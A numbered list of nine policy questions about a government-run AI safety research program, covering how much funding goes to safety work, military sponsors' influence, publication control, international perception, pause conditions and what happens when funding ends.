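1. How much of the money must go to safety work, and who will check?
2. Can any of it pay for training frontier models, and who can approve an exception?
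3. Who chooses the research problems, and can military sponsors outvote everyone else?
4. Who can block publication, and must they explain why to anyone outside the agency?
5. What would Chinese officials see the program buying and building?
6. Could researchers in other countries use the results to make their own AI safer?
7. What finding would make the program pause or change course, and who could overrule that decision?
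8. When does the money end, and what happens to the staff and students?
9. Could a civilian program do most of the same work?
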